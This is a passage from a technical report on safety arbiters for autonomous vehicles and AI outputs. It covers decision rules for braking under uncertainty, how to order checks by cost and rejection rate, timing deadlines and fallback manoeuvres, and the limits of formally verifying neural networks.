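The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August approved an expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the outage. Commission staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars drive safely (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Neither the approval nor the DMV's announcement imposes a penalty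 for the outage.

The DMV did restrict Waymo later in the year over a different issue. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the DMV ordered the company off the state's freeways in November. Waymo linked the order to its cars' encounters with roadworks on Highway 101.

### Two rules for choosing a safe output

When no check has settled a conflict, an arbiter can compare the possible losses. Take the report's opening example, in which a camera reports a clear lane and a lidar reports an object 40 metres ahead. Let F be the loss from braking hard for nothing and M the loss from driving into a real obstacle. With F = 1 and M = 1,000, the losses are:

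| Action | Lane is clear | Obstacle is real |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 |

(The zero for braking is a simplification, because at that distance the car might still hit the object at low speed.)

One rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Braking can lose at most 1 and continuing can lose at most 1,000, so the car brakes. The rule needs no probabilities, which helps when the subsystems' confidence scores are unreliable. But the car would still brake if the chance of an obstacle were one in a billion, so following the rule strictly would mean braking for every speck in the lidar data.

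The other rule is to minimise the expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, braking has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and continuing has one of pM. Braking is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

With these numbers, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the chance of an obstacle is 5%, the expected loss is 50 for continuing and 0.95 for braking.

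A threshold of 0.1% means that a car should brake even when about 999 in 1,000 such alarms are false. Uber introduced action suppression to avoid braking for false alarms. The rule also works only if the probabilities are well calibrated near 0.1%, and engineers would need many thousands of examples to check that.

### The lorry behind

If a lorry is close behind the car, and hard braking carries a 10% chance that the lorry hits it, with a loss of 500, then braking adds an expected loss of 50 whether or not there is an obstacle. F rises to 51. M is now the net loss that braking prevents, so it falls to 950. The threshold becomes 51/1,001, or about 5.1%.

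At a 5% chance of an obstacle, the expected loss is now 51 for braking and 50 for continuing. The decision was easy without the lorry, but now the two options are nearly tied and the rule slightly favours continuing.

A near tie between two bad actions is a reason to look for a third. Suppose gentle braking cuts the chance of a collision with the lorry to 1% and halves the loss from hitting the obstacle. Its expected loss is then about 31, well below that of an emergency stop or full speed. An arbiter limited to those two actions could not choose gentle braking.

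The worst-case rule handles the lorry badly. With a loss of 500 for that collision, it still favours braking at any probability. If someone judges being hit by the lorry to be the worse accident and sets its loss at 1,200, the rule favours continuing, even when the obstacle is 90% likely to be real and the lorry is 90% likely to stop in time. With the same numbers, the expected-loss rule would favour braking whenever the chance of an obstacle was above about 12%.

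Both rules give the right answer for Cruise, which was to stay put. Staying would have briefly blocked a lane, while moving risked dragging a person. If those outcomes are assigned losses of 1 and 1,000, the car should have stayed if there was even a 0.1% chance that someone was underneath, and it had just hit something that its own software treated as a possible person. But the software acted as if the side-impact label were certain, and so as if that chance were zero.

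For Waymo, the problem was F. When staff answer within seconds, waiting at a dark traffic light does little harm, so a car should ask even if the chance that it would be wrong to proceed is only 1%. When the answer takes ten minutes and the car is blocking a junction that an ambulance may need, the expected loss from waiting might be 20 instead of 1. The threshold then rises to about 2%, so a car with the same 1% chance of being wrong should go. The car can't calculate F from its own sensors, because F depends on how many other cars are in the queue, so the operator would have to send it the current waiting time.

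## What the checks cost, their order, and where formal checks are possible

The main cost of Waymo's confirmations was delay, but a check can also cost money and labour. Someone has to write its rules, supply the equipment it needs and put up with its false alarms. The main costs in the eight cases were:

| Case | Time | Extra equipment | People's work | False alarms or needless caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
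| Gilpin's synthesizer | – | None | Rules for every monitor, and a list of priorities | Flagged nearly 10% of sound objects |
| Voting channels | – | A third sensor type with its own software | About 2,450 trials per channel for one kind of scene | Very rare if errors are independent |
| Diagnostic graphs | 0.1 to 3.3 ms | None | A map of faults and tests | About 15% of reported faults were not real |
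| SafetyNet | – | None | Hand-written limits and traffic rules | 29.5% more passive behaviour |
| Perception Simplex | Up to 48 ms | A lidar | A detection proof for each type of lidar | Needless stops in 9 of 10 runs past an obstacle in the next lane |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | – | Computing power for a second driving system | Six or seven years on the classical system | – |
| Plan checking with VAL | Up to 15 rounds with a language model | None | A description of every action | None, if the description is right |
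| Waymo's confirmations | Seconds normally, minutes in the outage | A mobile connection | One operator for about 43 cars | Part of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more |

The on-board checks with measured times all finished within 50 milliseconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels one metre. The human work the checks require is a bigger burden than their running time, and some of it recurs, because a new lidar requires a new detection proof and a new country requires new traffic rules. VAL's description of the actions requires less repeated work, because one description serves any number of plans.

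False alarms add up because the checks run so often. A check that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so even if it wrongly rejects only 1 output in 10,000, it raises three or four false alarms an hour. Developers can reduce that number, but the methods for doing so usually have other drawbacks. Voting requires a third sensor, and the Safety Shell adds delay.

### Run times of general checks

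Reachable sets can check a driving decision more generally than any single formula. For each time step, software calculates every position and speed the car could have while carrying out the action, then removes those in which it would hit something. If none are left at some step, the action is unsafe.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies this check to actions that a language model proposes. In one scene, the researchers told GPT-4o to drive faster as the car approached a junction, and the model proposed accelerating into the right-hand lane. The check rejected this action because, by 2.4 seconds into the prediction, every state the car could reach overlapped with the predicted position of the vehicle in front. It also rejected the second proposal, moving right at a steady speed, and accepted the third, slowing down in the current lane.

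Checking up to three proposals, each 25 time steps ahead, took an average of 33 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 18. The desktop computer used, with an AMD Ryzen 7 9800X processor and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card, is far more powerful than the computers many robots carry. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to propose the actions, in which time a car at 20 metres per second would travel 111 metres. Checking all 12 possible actions was still faster than waiting for GPT-4o, so an arbiter could work out the safe actions before the proposal arrives, as Wan and colleagues recommend for a different reason.

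However, the researchers measured those 33 milliseconds with the recorded paths of other vehicles and no traffic rules. The safety guarantee requires worst-case predictions of where other vehicles could go, and the paper gives no separate run time for that version.

In simulated motorway driving with worst-case predictions, the car had no collisions in 90 runs, whether or not the check included three German traffic rules. Adding the rules raised the share of time steps spent on emergency braking from 4–8% to about 26% and reduced the average distance covered from 86–114 metres to 70–86, but the car obeyed the rules more often. Much of the extra braking occurred because most scenes began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead. Two of the rules could also conflict. In the junction scene, the car could keep a safe distance only by braking abruptly, but another rule allowed abrupt braking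 only with good reason.

Rules about measurements over time take less computing time to test. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the slowest version of their monitor needed about 0.5 milliseconds for each new measurement on an Intel i9-10900K processor. But even a fast monitor can't always report a breach immediately. If a rule allows a subsystem five seconds to respond to a request, the monitor has to wait until the five seconds are over.

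An arbiter can also fix the computing time and accept more false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) does this on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a small NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer. The software encloses the car's reachable states in a chain of boxes that are always slightly too large, so they can overlap an obstacle the car would miss. The first pass uses 10 boxes. If time remains, the software halves the time step and tries again with 20 boxes, then 40, which fit more tightly.

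Each pass takes about twice as long as the one before. If the first took 2 milliseconds and the budget was 25 milliseconds, three passes would take 14 and a fourth would need another 16, so the software would stop after three. The researchers chose to fit in as many passes as possible and accepted occasional overruns, partly because the program ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee timing.

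### Which check to run first

When an output has to pass several checks, the arbiter can stop at the first failure. The order of the checks then affects the average checking time but not which outputs pass.

Take two neighbouring checks, A and B, with costs a and b and rejection probabilities p and q, and assume their results are independent. Running A first costs on average

a + (1 − p)b

because B runs only if A passes. Running B first costs b + (1 − q)a. Comparing the two, A should go first if pb is greater than qa, which rearranges to

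a/p < b/q

Swapping A and B doesn't affect the other checks. The earlier ones have already run, and the later ones run only if both A and B pass, which is equally likely in either order. So swapping any two neighbouring checks that are in the wrong order lowers the average cost. The best sequence therefore runs the checks in increasing order of cost divided by rejection probability.

*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of such ordering problems, gives this as the standard solution when a single failure settles the result. Versions of it have other names in other fields, and *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists "pipelined filter ordering" and "satisficing search". *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) uses a similar swap to find a broken part. If exactly one subsystem is faulty, the search costs least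 when the next subsystem tested is always the one with the lowest ratio of testing cost to probability of being faulty.

Here is an invented example with four independent checks:

| Check | Cost | Chance of rejection | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | 0.1 ms | 10% | 1 ms |
| Collision with reported objects | 1 ms | 20% | 5 ms |
| Reachable sets | 10 ms | 30% | 33 ms |
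| Detailed simulation | 100 ms | 40% | 250 ms |

In this order, the second check runs on 90% of outputs, the third on 72% and the fourth on 50.4%. The average time is

0.1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.72 × 10 + 0.504 × 100 = 58.6 ms

In the reverse order, every output goes through the simulation, and the average is about 106.5 milliseconds.

Running the fastest checks first is right here only because slower checks have higher ratios of running time to rejection rate. If a 1-millisecond check rejected 1% of outputs and a 10-millisecond check rejected 50%, their ratios would be 100 and 20, so the slower check should go first. That order would take an average of 10.5 milliseconds per output instead of 10.9.

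### Dependent checks and unequal harms

Two checks that use the same lidar data will often reject the same outputs. Suppose the reachable-set check rejected only 22% of outputs, including every one that the collision check rejects. Its ratio across all outputs would be 45 milliseconds, which would put it before the simulation. But it would reject only 2.5% of the outputs that pass the collision check, so its ratio after that check would be 400 milliseconds. The simulation should then go third, before the reachable-set check, if its results are independent of the other checks' results.

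An engineer can compare all 24 orders of four checks, but comparing every order becomes impractical with many dependent checks. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for such checks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, a known method guarantees an average cost within four times the minimum.

The rejection chances also change with the weather and traffic. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) therefore evaluates an order by its highest average cost over a range of possible chances. When all checks cost the same, it gives a method that stays within twice the optimum.

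The ordering rule doesn't account for the severity of the harm each check prevents. Suppose 12 milliseconds remain and two checks take 10 each, so only one can run. One rejects 30% of trajectories for discomfort, and the other rejects 1% because they would hit someone. The rule puts the comfort check first. But if a collision counts as 1,000 times worse than discomfort, the collision check prevents about 33 times as much expected harm in the same time. The braking threshold in the previous section depends on the same kinds of losses.

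This matters only if the arbiter would act on an output that has passed some but not all of its checks. If the arbiter uses the fallback whenever a check is unfinished, no partly checked trajectory reaches the controls, and it can order the checks for speed alone.

### Deadlines

An output that passes all four checks in the example takes 111.1 milliseconds in either order. If the fastest check runs first, any output that reaches the simulation also takes 111.1 milliseconds, even if the simulation rejects it. In that order, about half of all outputs would miss a 100-millisecond deadline, although the average time is only 58.6 milliseconds. Running the checks in parallel would take 100 milliseconds, which leaves no time to act on the results, and every output would use the full 111.1 milliseconds of computing.

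A deadline of this length is realistic. *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (2025) describes a planner that must produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Planning takes 54.2 milliseconds on average and mostly between 45 and 65. If *SanDRA*'s check kept its speed on the planner's computer, it would usually fit in the remaining time. But if planning took 65 milliseconds and the check took 51, which is one standard deviation above its average, the total of 116 milliseconds would miss the deadline.

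The arbiter therefore needs a safe output ready before it starts checking, such as the fail-safe trajectories in arbitration graphs. *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) requires every plan for a small drone to end with a manoeuvre that stops it in a hover. While the drone flies the first part of one plan, the software looks for the next one. If it finds none in time, the drone completes the old plan and hovers. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the same rule to cars, which fall back on the escape manoeuvre verified in the previous step.

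The escape has to be fairly quick. A car travelling at 20 metres per second takes ten seconds to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and two and a half seconds if it brakes at 8. Other vehicles could reach much more of the road in ten seconds than in two and a half, so a check that assumes gentle braking will reject many reasonable trajectories.

Computing in advance every state from which a car could stay safe forever would avoid some of this work, but the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that this is usually too slow to do while driving. Newer methods calculate a smaller region that is certain to be safe. The review also warns that the escape manoeuvre may cause a collision if other drivers break the rules.

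### Why checking can be easier than finding

A program may have to try over a million combinations to solve a puzzle with 20 yes-or-no choices, but it can check a proposed solution by testing only that combination. Each further choice doubles the number of combinations but adds only a little work to the check. Bowers and Ludäscher point to the same asymmetry in NP-complete problems, where a program can check a solution quickly but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case.

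The saving depends on having something specific to check, such as the list of steps in a plan or a certificate of a few numbers for a large prime. Without such evidence, the arbiter may have to use a weaker test. Cook's *Automation and Validation* gives the example of a transaction whose inputs must equal its outputs. A transaction that fails this check must contain an error, but a payment of the right amount to the wrong person would pass.

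### Neural networks

An arbiter can quickly test one trajectory from a neural network. Proving that a property holds for every trajectory the network could produce is much harder, even for developers with full access to the network.

Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A unit is on in the first case and off in the second. Once a program fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, and the program can easily check whether any input that produces this pattern breaks the specification. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the program can't check them one by one.

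Deciding whether any permitted input can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete for these networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty to the on-off choices and shows that it arises even with one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) corrects flaws in earlier proofs of the general result. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the problem remains NP-complete even when every layer is four units wide.

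The problem is harder still for other designs. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that it is undecidable for some networks that process graphs, so no program can answer it correctly in every case. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove the same for an idealised transformer, the design behind most language models. If the transformer uses numbers of fixed length, as real computers do, the problem can become decidable, but some versions are at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, a class that includes harder problems than NP does.

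These results describe the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winning tool settled 2,575 questions in the main contest, proving the specification in 1,493 and finding an input that violated it in the other 1,082. It ran on a rented server with 32 virtual processors and an A10G graphics card, and some of the networks had millions of parameters.

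Time limits formal checks as well as network size. For an extra contest on image-recognising transformers, the proposers had to cut the networks to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the tools still had up to 100 seconds per question. Developers can wait that long before they release a network, but it is too long for a check in a moving car.

The tools sometimes disagreed and the organisers often didn't know the right answer, so the contest also needed a way to settle disagreements. The organisers put the burden of proof on any tool that claimed a specification was broken. That tool had to supply an input that broke the specification, which the organisers could confirm by running the network once. A claim that no such input exists has no equally simple test. Kaulen and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to supply proofs of those claims too.

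Even the simple test could find that an input broke a specification on one computer but not on another, because rounding differs slightly between machines. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported answers from one tool, CORA, rose from 2 to 20. The winning tool had none under either rule. So a formal check also depends on whether the arithmetic in the proof matches the arithmetic on the machine that runs the network.

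### Where formal checks are possible

Formal checks are strongest where people can write down what counts as correct, as the following comparison shows.

| Domain | Specification available | Strongest check | Main assumptions | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | A formal theorem and its definitions | A proof checker such as Lean | The checker's core program is correct | Whether the theorem says what its author meant |
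| Programs | The required output for every permitted input | A machine-checked proof | The compiler, hardware and surroundings behave as described | Missing requirements and unexpected uses |
| Symbolic plans | Preconditions, effects and a goal | A step-by-step plan checker such as VAL | The description matches the world | Anything the description omits |
| Vehicle motion | Physical limits, safe distances and some traffic rules | Reachable sets, or a proof such as the safe-distance formula | Perception is right, and other vehicles stay within stated limits | Unreported obstacles and behaviour outside the limits |
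| Object recognition | No complete definition of, say, a pedestrian | A proof that small changes to an image don't change its label | The original label is right | Unfamiliar objects, weather and larger changes |
| Open-ended advice | None for the whole answer | Exact tests of sums and citations, plus expert review | The sources and the expert are reliable | Whether the advice is good for this person |

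The main obstacle to formally checking programs and proofs has been labour. Cook calls formal proofs of correctness extremely tedious and expensive to write, but thinks they become much more attractive if an AI system can produce the proof along with the result. People would still have to read the specification, and Cook considers a wrong specification far more likely than a bug in the proof checker.

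His own example is collision-avoidance software he looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. Engineers had formally verified it, but the proof assumed that two aircraft were flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Even a flawless proof could therefore guarantee little about real aircraft, which climb, turn and meet gusts of wind.

Developers can prove a property of a vehicle's motion in advance or check each output on the road. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) compares these methods and combines them. Unlike a check on the road, a proof made in advance can cover infinitely many situations. Checking on the road also adds a danger, because the program that does it, called a monitor, may have bugs. The paper uses a tool called VeriPhy to prove that the monitor is correct and to preserve that proof down to the machine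 code the robot runs. The monitor still needs accurate measurements of the robot's position.

Object recognition lacks a specification because nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian. Developers can prove something narrower, for example that an image's label stays the same when each colour value shifts by at most 1 part in 255. The competition applied this test to its two image transformers, which labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A network can pass the test on an image it has labelled wrongly, because the test shows only that the label is stable. Perception Simplex avoids having to define a pedestrian by checking only whether something blocks the road.

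An arbiter can divide open-ended advice similarly. If a language model recommends a loan, ordinary software can recalculate the repayments and check the quoted interest rate against the lender's terms. Whether the borrower should take the loan depends on facts the model may not have, such as how secure the borrower's job is, so the arbiter would have to ask about them.
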